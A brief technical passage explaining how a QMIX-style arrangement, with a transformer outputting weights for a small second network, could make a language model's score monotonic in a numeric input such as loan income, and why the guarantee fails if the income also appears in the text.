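For a language model, it is also unclear what monotonicity in the input would mean, since words have no natural order. The property makes sense for numbers that accompany a text, such as the income in a loan application, and the arrangement in QMIX would guarantee it there. A transformer with unrestricted weights could read the text and output the weights of a small second network, which would apply their absolute values to the income. For any fixed text, the score would then never fall as the income rises, provided the income reached the score only through the second network. If the income also appeared in the text, changing it there would change the second network's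 weights, and the proof would no longer apply.
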